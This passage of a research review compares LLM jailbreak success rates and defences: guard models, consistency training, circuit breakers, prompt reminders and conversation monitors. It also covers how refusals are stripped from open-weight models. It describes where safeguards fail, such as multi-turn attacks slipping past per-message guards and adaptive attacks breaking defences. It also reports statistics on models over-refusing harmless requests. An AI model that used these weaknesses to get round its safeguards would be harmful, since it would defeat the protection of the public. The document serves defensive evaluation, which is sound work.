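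Rates may understate the danger because an attacker can try many jailbreaks and may need only one detailed answer. Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested scored poorly, but taking the best answer to each request raised the average score to 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Zhu and colleagues also report results that weaken the argument that jailbreaks limit the danger by making answers less accurate, and they advise developers of leading models not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

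However, those scores of 0.95 and 0.96 apply only to an attacker who can tell which answer is best. In the study, the judge picked the best answer, partly for how convincing it sounded. A beginner with 37 sets of technical instructions, some of them wrong, might not know which to trust. An expert could probably tell, but would need the help less.

How much a high attack success rate (ASR) indicates real danger probably depends on the harm. Someone who wants a scam or an abusive message can see at once whether the text is good enough, and it doesn't have to be true. For these harms, the model's compliance is most of what matters, and an attacker who keeps trying will succeed more often than a single-try ASR suggests. For weapons and difficult cyberattacks, a high ASR is much weaker evidence of danger, because it doesn't show whether the instructions work or whether the person could have managed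 without them.

The jailbreak studies described here measured only the models' answers, so they don't show what people could do with them. A controlled trial could settle much of this. Researchers would give people without expertise a safe stand-in for a dangerous task and randomly assign them to use a search engine alone, a search engine with a jailbroken model, or a search engine with a version of the same model that never refuses. If the jailbroken model helped no more than the search engine alone, the rates would overstate the danger. If it helped as much as the version that never refuses, the jailbreak would have bypassed the refusals without making the model less useful to an attacker.

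Cybersecurity may be the easiest place to start, because running an exploit on a test machine shows clearly whether it works. Nikolić and colleagues suggest pairing such tasks with research access to models that have no refusal training. It would also help to know how real attackers behave, including how many times they try before giving up. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and would prioritize building one over expanding the existing benchmarks.

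## Which defences reduce harmful output?

The evidence is strongest for guard models, especially when a service runs several of them on both requests and answers. In one comparison, combinations of guards cut attack success by 85% to 100%. Some kinds of training also cut it by two-thirds or more without slowing the model. But most tests used fixed attacks in single messages, and nearly every defence that stops many harmful requests also blocks some harmless ones.

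### The price in harmless requests

A fairly accurate filter can still block mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones would block 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the requests it blocks would be harmful.

Catching more attacks would barely improve the ratio of harmless to harmful requests blocked. If the filter stopped 99% of harmful requests, it would block 20 harmless requests for each harmful one. Blocking 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 2% would cut the ratio to about 1.1. The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much. If one request in 100 were harmful, the original filter would block only 2.2 harmless requests for each harmful one.

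Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, a common set, contains safe questions with alarming words. A model that refuses 8% of such prompts would normally refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests, so these rates can't be used directly in the calculation above.

Several of the studies below report relative cuts in the attack success rate (ASR), not percentage points, so a 75% cut could mean a fall from 80% to 20% or from 8% to 2%.

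### Adding reworded requests to refusal training

If a model refuses plain requests but answers reworded ones, a developer can add reworded requests to the training data, each paired with a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with requests reworded in the past tense, which stopped the attack but made the model refuse far more harmless requests.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues ran a broader test in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They put each of a set of harmful requests from HarmBench into several jailbreaks, including role-play. They kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models to respond to each jailbreak with the reply that an older model, Gemma 2, had given to the plain request.

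The attack success rate (ASR) against the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 76.4% to 6.1% on one set of requests and from 55.5% to 17.4% on another. The share of harmless but jailbreak-like prompts that the model answered also fell, from 97.1% to 69.9%. The researchers did not add examples of harmless requests, which developers normally include to limit over-refusal, so a full training run that included them might cause less over-refusal.

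### Consistency training

Irpan and colleagues focused mainly on consistency training, which uses the model's own reply to a plain request as the training target for the jailbroken version. A model that already refuses the plain request learns to refuse the jailbroken version too. Nobody has to write new refusals, and the model can't pick up an older model's behaviour or an outdated policy from the examples.

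Another version matches the model's internal activations instead of its words, adjusting the weights until the activations for the jailbroken prompt resemble those for the plain one. The table shows the results for two Gemma 3 models, in percent. The harmful requests come from ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and the harmless ones from XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| Model and training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
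|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no extra training | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Replies from an older model | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| Consistent replies | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Consistent activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no extra training | 88.8 | 51.4 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Replies from an older model | 3.9 | 18.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| Consistent replies | 33.7 | 20.3 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
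| Consistent activations | 72.4 | 43.2 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

For the larger model, consistent replies gave nearly as much protection as the older model's replies and caused much less over-refusal. For the smaller model, far more attacks on ClearHarm succeeded with consistent replies than with the older model's replies. Matching activations protected both models least but had no visible side effects.

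The closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. Training it on consistent replies cut its ASR on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it then answered only 73.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 87.5% after training on an older model's replies. Irpan and colleagues say that milder training settings reduced over-refusal but gave less protection. Developers can probably adjust this trade-off more easily than they can avoid it.

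The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested their company's own models, using another Google model to judge the answers. When they checked the judge on deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with it on 91% of answers to harmful requests and 79% of answers to harmless ones. The harmless sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts, so a difference of a few points in the last two columns means little.

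The test mixed jailbreaks that the models had seen in training with others they hadn't, and the published rates combine the two, so they don't show how well the protection carries over to new forms of attack. *Snare* provides better evidence on this. It found that training on machine-optimised text also protected models against hand-written and model-written jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks Irpan and colleagues used also differ from much indirect prompting. They mostly added text around an intact request, while Galisai and colleagues rewrote the request itself. Training on consistent replies should work with either kind of prompt pair. Matching activations is harder to apply to a rewrite because it compares activations only over the text that both prompts share at the end, and a thorough rewrite may leave almost no shared text.

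Consistency training can only spread behaviour that a model already has, so a model that answers a plain harmful request will learn to answer the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues removed such cases from their data, but this would leave a developer with few training examples where a model's basic refusals are weak, as Llama-3.1-8B's were in Indian languages. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

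### Reasoning about a policy

Developers can also train a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. In principle, this could protect against indirect prompts better than memorised refusals do, because the policy applies to what the user wants, whatever form the request takes.

*SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, tested 13 attacks on ten models. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained in policy reasoning, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 16.8%. The survey suggests this training as one cause, along with more testing by outsiders and several layers of safeguards. The experiment included no version of o1-mini without the training, so it can't separate these causes.

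Some attacks also worked much more often than the average. An attack that has a language model rewrite the request worked on o1-mini 68.5% of the time, and a multi-turn attack worked 53% of the time. o1-mini also eventually complied with most of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense requests. If policy reasoning helps, it evidently helps more against some disguises than others.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

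Circuit breakers act on a model's activations rather than its choice of words. The developer fine-tunes the model on labelled harmful and harmless material to scramble activations associated with harmful output, so the model can't continue such output coherently. Because the training targets harmful content rather than particular wording, it might work well against new ways of disguising a request. Circuit breakers can also act in the middle of an answer, where ordinary refusal training has little influence.

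*SoK* tested circuit breakers on two older open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table compares circuit breakers with three defences that leave the model itself unchanged: a safety reminder in the system prompt, Llama Guard screening the request, and a detector that checks the model's activations before it answers. The figures are relative cuts in ASR, in percent. The averages, calculated from the published results, cover all 13 attacks.

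| Defence | Average, Mistral / Llama | Persuasion, Mistral / Llama | Multi-turn, Mistral / Llama | Added delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 71 / 77 | 68 / 96 | 63 / 24 | 0.21 |
| Safety reminder | 31 / 91 | 1 / 94 | 15 / 62 | 1.36 |
| Llama Guard | 69 / 58 | 33 / 36 | 21 / 52 | 0.82 |
| Activation detector | 88 / 92 | 100 / 100 | 32 / 46 | 3.23 |

Circuit breakers protected the two models fairly evenly and added almost no delay, but they slightly reduced accuracy on mathematics and logic. One of their weakest results was against the multi-turn attack on Llama, where they prevented only a quarter of the successful attacks. None of the four defences prevented two-thirds of the successful multi-turn attacks on either model.

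The activation detector did best on average and blocked every persuasive prompt. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's own harm signal detected persuasive prompts that Llama Guard 3 mostly missed. A company running an open-weight model can install such a detector because it has access to the activations, which most customers of a closed model don't have.

Latent adversarial training has a related aim. During training, a search looks for small changes to the model's activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, and the model learns to behave safely despite them. This prepares it for harmful internal states that no known prompt has produced. Irpan and colleagues describe the method but didn't test it, and *SoK* doesn't include it in its comparison of defences.

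### Safety instructions in the prompt

The defence with the least overhead is a reminder in the system prompt to behave responsibly. It needs no training or extra model, and in *SoK*'s tests it added 87 tokens.

How well a reminder works depends heavily on the model. In *SoK*'s tests, the reminder cut successful persuasion attacks by 94% on Llama but only 1% on Mistral. *SoK* attributes the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, which gave the reminder less to reinforce.

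In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with plainly worded unsafe requests. A reminder cut the share of these requests that Llama-3.1-8B accepted from 7.5% to 3.0%, but made almost no difference to Mistral-7B (28.0% to 27.8%). The acceptance rate rose slightly for Qwen2-7B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a small DeepSeek model. These rises are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the reminder helped these three models.

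A reminder can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. With the reminder, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 48%, while Qwen's fell from 80% to 75% and Mistral's hardly changed. A company should therefore test a reminder on its own model and tasks before relying on it.

Some developers put an example of a refusal in the prompt instead of an instruction. Helm and colleagues tried 220 such examples on each of 23 models and chose the one that best reduced attacks on that model. The share of harmless prompts that the models answered then fell from 73% to 41% by phrase matching, or from 68% to 47% with a language model as the judge. Where the researchers could make the comparison on new attacks, answers to harmless prompts fell about as much as harmful answers did. The example seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer in general, without helping them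 tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Restating the request's intent

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) has the model first identify the essential intention behind the user's message, then write an answer with that intention in view. This seems a sensible defence if indirect prompts are dangerous because they disguise the user's intention. The paper reports large and consistent safety gains without a loss of general helpfulness.

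Zhang, Chen and colleagues' independent test was much less favourable. Intention analysis reduced the rate at which five of the six open-weight models accepted plainly unsafe requests, most of all for Phi-3.5-Mini, from 31.5% to 7.0%, but raised it for Gemma-2-9B, from 11.1% to 15.0%. The defence also severely reduced accuracy on the same mathematics problems, from 81% to 62% for Llama, from 80% to 30% for Qwen and from 55% to 1% for Mistral. The fall to 1% suggests that the extra instructions often kept Mistral from giving a usable answer.

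Even on everyday questions, Qwen's rate of full refusal rose from 1.6% without the defence to 9.8% with it. On the 100,000 requests in the example above, an increase of that size would mean refusing about 8,200 more harmless requests to stop at most 100 harmful ones.

Intention analysis also relies on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that it did well overall on Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B but poorly against complex jailbreaks, which could interfere with the analysis. The paper proposes a competing method, so its researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses, but a defence that uses the same model to judge and answer a request is clearly open to this problem. A separate guard model at least doesn't have to answer the request as well.

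### What current guard models do

Guard models differ in size, in what they can read and in who writes the rules. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard of its own, describes the main competitors:

- Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and is built from Llama 4 Scout.
- Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has only 86 million parameters and looks for signs of jailbreaks and prompt injection in the user's message.
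- Qwen3Guard screens requests and answers in many languages.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and reasons about a policy before giving a verdict. It has no default policy, so whoever installs it has to write one.

Mistral released another guard, Shieldstral, in August 2026. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it has three billion parameters, screens text and images, and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Users write their rules in plain language and can change them without retraining the model.

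The announcement says both that Shieldstral outperforms models up to seven times its size and that it matches them on text. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), supports the weaker claim. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both had an overall F1 score of 84.9% on text. On a test of adapting to new policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Mistral ran these tests itself, and they measure how well the guards classify text, not how far Shieldstral would reduce a model's ASR.

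F1 combines recall and precision into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Like precision, it depends on how common harmful requests are. The filter in the example above would have an F1 of about 94% on a test in which half the requests were harmful, but 8% on traffic with one harmful request in 1,000. A buyer therefore can't tell from an F1 score how many harmless requests a filter will block.

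A low false positive rate has to be read alongside the detection rate, because a guard that rarely blocks anything will also rarely flag harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. That result would make Llama Guard 4 an excellent filter only if it also stopped a large share of attacks.

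### How well do guards stop jailbreaks?

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, made the broadest independent comparison. They measured how much each defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of five single-turn attacks on two older models, the open-weight Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Each attack had between 5 and 80 tries, depending on its type, and counted as successful if any try worked. The average ASR without a defence was about 96%, so readers can estimate the ASR that remained with each defence from the reduction it achieved.

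The table gives their results in percent. For "answer quality", another model compared the defended model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's, and the figure is the relative change in how often it preferred the defended model's. Luo and Han label one guard only as "OSS (20B)", which is almost certainly gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Guard | What it screens | Cut in ASR | Estimated ASR left | Answer quality |
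|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (86M) | Requests | 54.0 | 44 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Requests | 70.1 | 29 | −6.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | Requests | 79.9 | 19 | −9.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | Answers | 70.8 | 28 | −6.8 |
| Llama Guard (8B) | Answers | 67.0 | 32 | −4.1 |

A safety reminder alone cut the ASR by only 18.1%, which would leave it near 79%. Two other guards in the study did about as badly. One that screened answers cut the ASR by 15.8%, and a filter that looks for improbable text in requests cut it by 19.2%. The guards in the table did much better, but none came close to stopping all the attacks. The Llama Guard in this test is smaller than Llama Guard 4, so it belongs to an earlier generation.

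WildGuard did better on requests than on answers, even though a disguised request can still produce an openly harmful answer. The five attacks were mostly templates and machine-written text, which can look suspicious in themselves. A request written as theology or memoir has fewer such signs, so a guard could do better on answers than on requests for the kinds of rewriting that Galisai and colleagues tested.

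Zhang, Chen and colleagues found much weaker effects when they used the original Llama Guard to screen answers to plainly unsafe requests. The share of these requests that Mistral accepted fell only from 28.0% to 25.5%, and Qwen's share fell from 15.0% to 14.0%. For two other models, the rate rose by about two points. A guard can only block answers, so the rises must be noise, and the small falls may be too.

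That study also found that Llama Guard barely changed refusals on XSTest for several models but sharply lowered their scores in two professional subjects. Llama's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, about what guessing would achieve. Either the guard blocked most of the answers or something went wrong in the scoring, but the paper doesn't show which. A clinic or law firm should check for a similar drop before installing a guard, even if the guard's average false positive rate is low.

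Cisco, which sells products that protect AI systems, attacked the two gpt-oss-safeguard models as if they were chatbots. The multi-turn ASR was 78.57% for the larger model and 91.84% for the smaller, each higher than for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. OpenAI doesn't intend the safeguard models for chat, and the test didn't measure how well they filter another model's text. The results are still a reason not to use one in place of the chat model in the hope of getting better refusals.

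### Combining guards

Luo and Han's main result is that combining defences works much better than using one alone. Their strongest combination used Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the request, added a safety reminder, and then ran three guards on the answer. It cut the ASR by 97.4%, from about 96% to between 2% and 3%. The extra models had 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to each answer. A much lighter combination, Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the request, cut the ASR by 86.7% with no measurable delay.

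They then tried three combinations on newer closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with harmful goals that mostly hadn't appeared in the earlier test. The combinations cut harmful output by 85% to 100%, so the protection wasn't specific to old models. The light pair refused 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the heavier combinations refused 7.2% to 8.0%. Neither model had refused any without the guards.

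The light pair had little effect on XSTest's borderline questions, but it lowered answer quality on ordinary instructions by 6.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% for Gemini. Testing with XSTest alone would not have shown this drop. Guards on the request don't change the answers to requests they let through, so they probably blocked a fair number of ordinary instructions, perhaps because long instructions look more like jailbreaks than short questions do.

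Each added guard also stops fewer additional harmful requests while blocking about as many additional harmless ones. Suppose a second filter is added to the one in the first example. It is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, and either filter can block a request. Together they would stop 99 of the 100 harmful requests, up from 90, and about 3,956 harmless ones, up from 1,998. Stopping nine more harmful requests would mean blocking nearly 2,000 more harmless ones, or about 218 for each. Real guards often make the same mistakes, so the second one might catch fewer attacks than this while blocking fewer harmless requests.

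### One message or the whole conversation?

A guard that reads each message separately may miss an attack spread over several messages. *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of multi-turn attacks by Zhang and colleagues, describes Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard as judging each request and answer without the rest of the conversation. In *SoK*'s tests, Llama Guard removed only 21% of the multi-turn attack's successes on Mistral and 52% on Llama. Luo and Han tested no multi-turn attacks, so their high figures may not hold for conversations.

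Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, use a guard to monitor the whole conversation. The system calculates a safety score after each exchange and ends the conversation if the score falls to a set threshold. The score can come from an existing guard model, which may read only the latest exchange or also consider earlier ones. The researchers leave the choice between these two types to be settled by experiment.

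The system sets its threshold in a new way, using recorded jailbreak conversations in which the first unsafe answer has been marked. To stop a share γ of attacks before that answer, it takes n recordings and picks the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of them in time. With 99 recordings and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 90 of them. A new attack of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped before the user sees an unsafe answer, however good or bad the underlying guard is.

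The guarantee has three limits. It holds only if new attacks come from the same mix as the recorded ones, so it can fail once attackers change their methods. It also applies to each conversation separately. If an attacker started ten conversations, each with an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. Finally, it doesn't limit how many harmless conversations are cut off, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. With a weak guard, the threshold would have to be so strict that many ordinary users would be cut off.

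Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem report that the guarantee held in their experiments, which included an automated attacker. Combining the guard's score with a measure of how unusual a conversation looks also led to fewer false refusals than using the score alone.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Adaptive attacks have broken most published defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), for example, reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences.

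Most of the figures in this section therefore measure how well a defence protects against people who reuse known jailbreaks. The protection is probably lower against someone who studies the defence, but the fixed test can't show how much lower. The defences could also rank differently against such an attacker. Luo and Han acknowledge that they chose their attacks for how well they worked on undefended models, which may have left out attacks suited to a particular guard.

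The defences still have some value, because many people who try a jailbreak have probably copied it from somewhere, and a defence that takes much longer to get past will put off some of the rest. But a 97% cut doesn't mean that only 3% of determined attackers will succeed.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the defences by the strength of the evidence that they reduce harmful output. Defences rank higher for independent tests, tests on open-weight models and tests against a wide range of attacks. Only Conf-Guard's results included a test designed around the defence, in which an attacker worked against the guarded system.

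| Rank | Defence | Main evidence | Side effects and running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several guard models together | Luo and Han: ASR cut by 85–100% on four models, single messages only | Refused 1–8% of borderline harmless prompts; up to 43 billion extra parameters |
| 2 | One guard model (WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard, older Llama Guard) | Luo and Han: cut by 67–80%; *SoK*: Llama Guard cut by 58–69%, less for persuasion | Answer quality down 4–10%; one extra model |
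| 3 | Circuit breakers | *SoK*: cut by 71–77% on two open-weight models, but 24–63% for a multi-turn attack | Small loss of accuracy; almost no delay |
| 4 | Consistency training on replies | Irpan and colleagues: large cuts on five models, tested by their maker | Over-refusal from slight to severe; no running cost |
| 5 | Reworded requests in refusal data | Irpan and colleagues: large cuts on three models; Andriushchenko and Flammarion: past-tense attacks stopped on one | Often severe over-refusal; no running cost |
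| 6 | Safety reminder in the prompt | *SoK*: cut by 91% on Llama, 31% on Mistral; Luo and Han: 18% | Can reduce accuracy; very cheap |
| 7 | Restating the intent | Zhang, Chen and colleagues: helped five of six models with plain requests; *Reactivating Alignment*: weak against complex jailbreaks | More over-refusal and large losses of accuracy |
| 8 | Monitoring whole conversations | Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem: guarantee held in their own tests | Depends on the underlying guard |
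| 9 | Shieldstral | *Shieldstral*: maker's classification tests, no ASR | Small model; over-refusal in use unknown |
| 10 | Reasoning about a policy | *SoK*: lowest average ASR of ten models, cause unclear | Longer answers to generate |
| 11 | Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard | *GuardrailAgent*: Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts; neither is in the ASR comparisons above | One extra model |
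| 12 | Latent adversarial training | Plausible mechanism, absent from the comparisons above | Costly training; no running cost |

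## What changes when the user holds the weights?

Most of the defences described so far work only while somebody keeps them running, and a person with a private copy of a model can turn them off. The attack success rate (ASR) under indirect prompting is therefore a sensible measure for a company's product, but only a lower bound on what a determined private user could get from the same model. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that keep working when the user holds the weights, and the most promising so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

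### Two kinds of user

A company that serves an open-weight model to customers can add any available defence, including guard models, watch for misuse and close accounts. Its customers can change only the text they send, so indirect prompting is one of the main threats. The company should measure the attack success rate of the finished product, because the model alone may have a much higher rate. If the model answers 70% of disguised harmful requests and the company's filters stop 90% of those answers, users receive answers to 7% of the requests.

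A private user runs the weights on a personal or rented machine, and can alter the model or leave out the filters, which Casper and colleagues call trivial to disable. The developer can't see the conversations or cut the user off. The user can also send any prompt that a customer could, so a determined private user could achieve at least the bare model's ASR.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) may be far lower than the rate at which it produces harmful output once a user has removed its refusals. If one model has an ASR of 30% and another 70%, a company has good reason to prefer the first, but the difference could vanish once somebody has removed the refusals from both. The ASR is still informative about unmodified models, which many private users run.

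In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after they bypassed its safeguards. They didn't use indirect prompting, so the 99.4% can't be compared with the rates for rewritten requests or conversations.

### How common are altered models?

People can remove a model's refusals by retraining it or editing its weights, then share the altered version with others who have no technical skill. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests about subjects such as crime and election disinformation. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion.

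Estimates of how many altered models exist depend on what researchers count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original altered models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on home computers. The report relies on a language model to sort the search results, and nobody checked that model's accuracy against human labels.

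Each of the two studies found rapid growth within its own data, but they used different search methods and periods, so they can't be combined to show a trend. 10a Labs links some of the recent growth to an automated tool released in late 2025. The monthly number of original altered models published rose from about 89 before the tool's release to about 338 afterwards. According to an NPR report from May 2026, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

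Finding out what people do with these models is much harder. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total, but one person can download the same model many times. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

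These figures show that altered models are easy to get and that developers build on them, but they don't measure harm. Most evidence of misuse is anecdotal. WYSU reports, for example, that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

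Hosting platforms can restrict altered models, but they have done so unevenly, and copies survive. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues found. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the platform after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies of those models remained available elsewhere.

Ordinary hosted services rarely offer altered models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. But a company can choose to sell access to altered models, and 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own. A company's defences therefore protect the public only if the company wants to use them.

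### Making refusal hard to train away

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later training can't easily remove their safeguards. They usually measure this resistance in fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights based on a batch of examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method withstood hundreds of steps, while a few had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

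*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites later tests in which the same method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. It concludes from a review of the field that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing techniques. Published claims are also hard to compare, because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make results comparable by running the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models.

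Safeguards can also fail by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breakers and trained them further on encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons, the protection quickly wore off. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could weaken the model's safeguards in the same way, so it should repeat its safety tests after any further training.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

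Removing a model's refusals can't bring out information the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document caught by a search for suspicious keywords, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents caught by the search in the final stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

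The researchers then measured what the models knew about subjects related to biological weapons, using questions that are harmless in themselves. Standard multiple-choice scores would have been misleading, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not affect their general abilities.

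The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 fine-tuning steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the study withstood. But the models were small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger ones, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering.

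The main weakness of a filtered model is that it can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they would otherwise have failed. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They note that a person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model's help. Training models on false information about the same subjects gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

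According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a scam or an abusive message. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and it remains an open question whether developers can remove the attackers' skills without also removing the defenders'.

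Removing cyberattack material from a model's training can have only a modest effect on its hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot made such cuts before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro openly. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would have had without the cuts.

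One likely reason is that the cuts came late. Kimi's launch announcement describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start. Still, Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and it reported that a DeepSeek open-weight model scored higher, at 85.7%.

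### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can alter the model to see what users might achieve by doing the same. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that the usual refusal tests cover only the released version, while a determined attacker would change it.

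The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

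The biology results show how much a refusal test can miss. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the estimate for human experts, though it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three.

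Training for cybersecurity made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and its failures came mostly from general problems such as poor use of time and tools. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It also found that other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The company was judging its own product, but it used an attacker far better equipped than most and published results that an ordinary refusal test would have missed.

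The test may still have understated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that more elaborate tools might have improved the results. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so the test doesn't show how capable those would have become.

OpenAI's reassuring result doesn't apply to newer models. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were much more capable than o3, which dates from early 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the high-risk threshold. Their method is now more useful than their conclusion, because researchers can use it to test what a model could do after an attacker removes its refusals.

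The study also gives some evidence on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology texts in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the texts on a subject. A model that sees half of them may still learn most of what they contain.

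### The argument over release

The strongest argument against publishing a powerful model's weights is that nobody can undo it. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many requests. But the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

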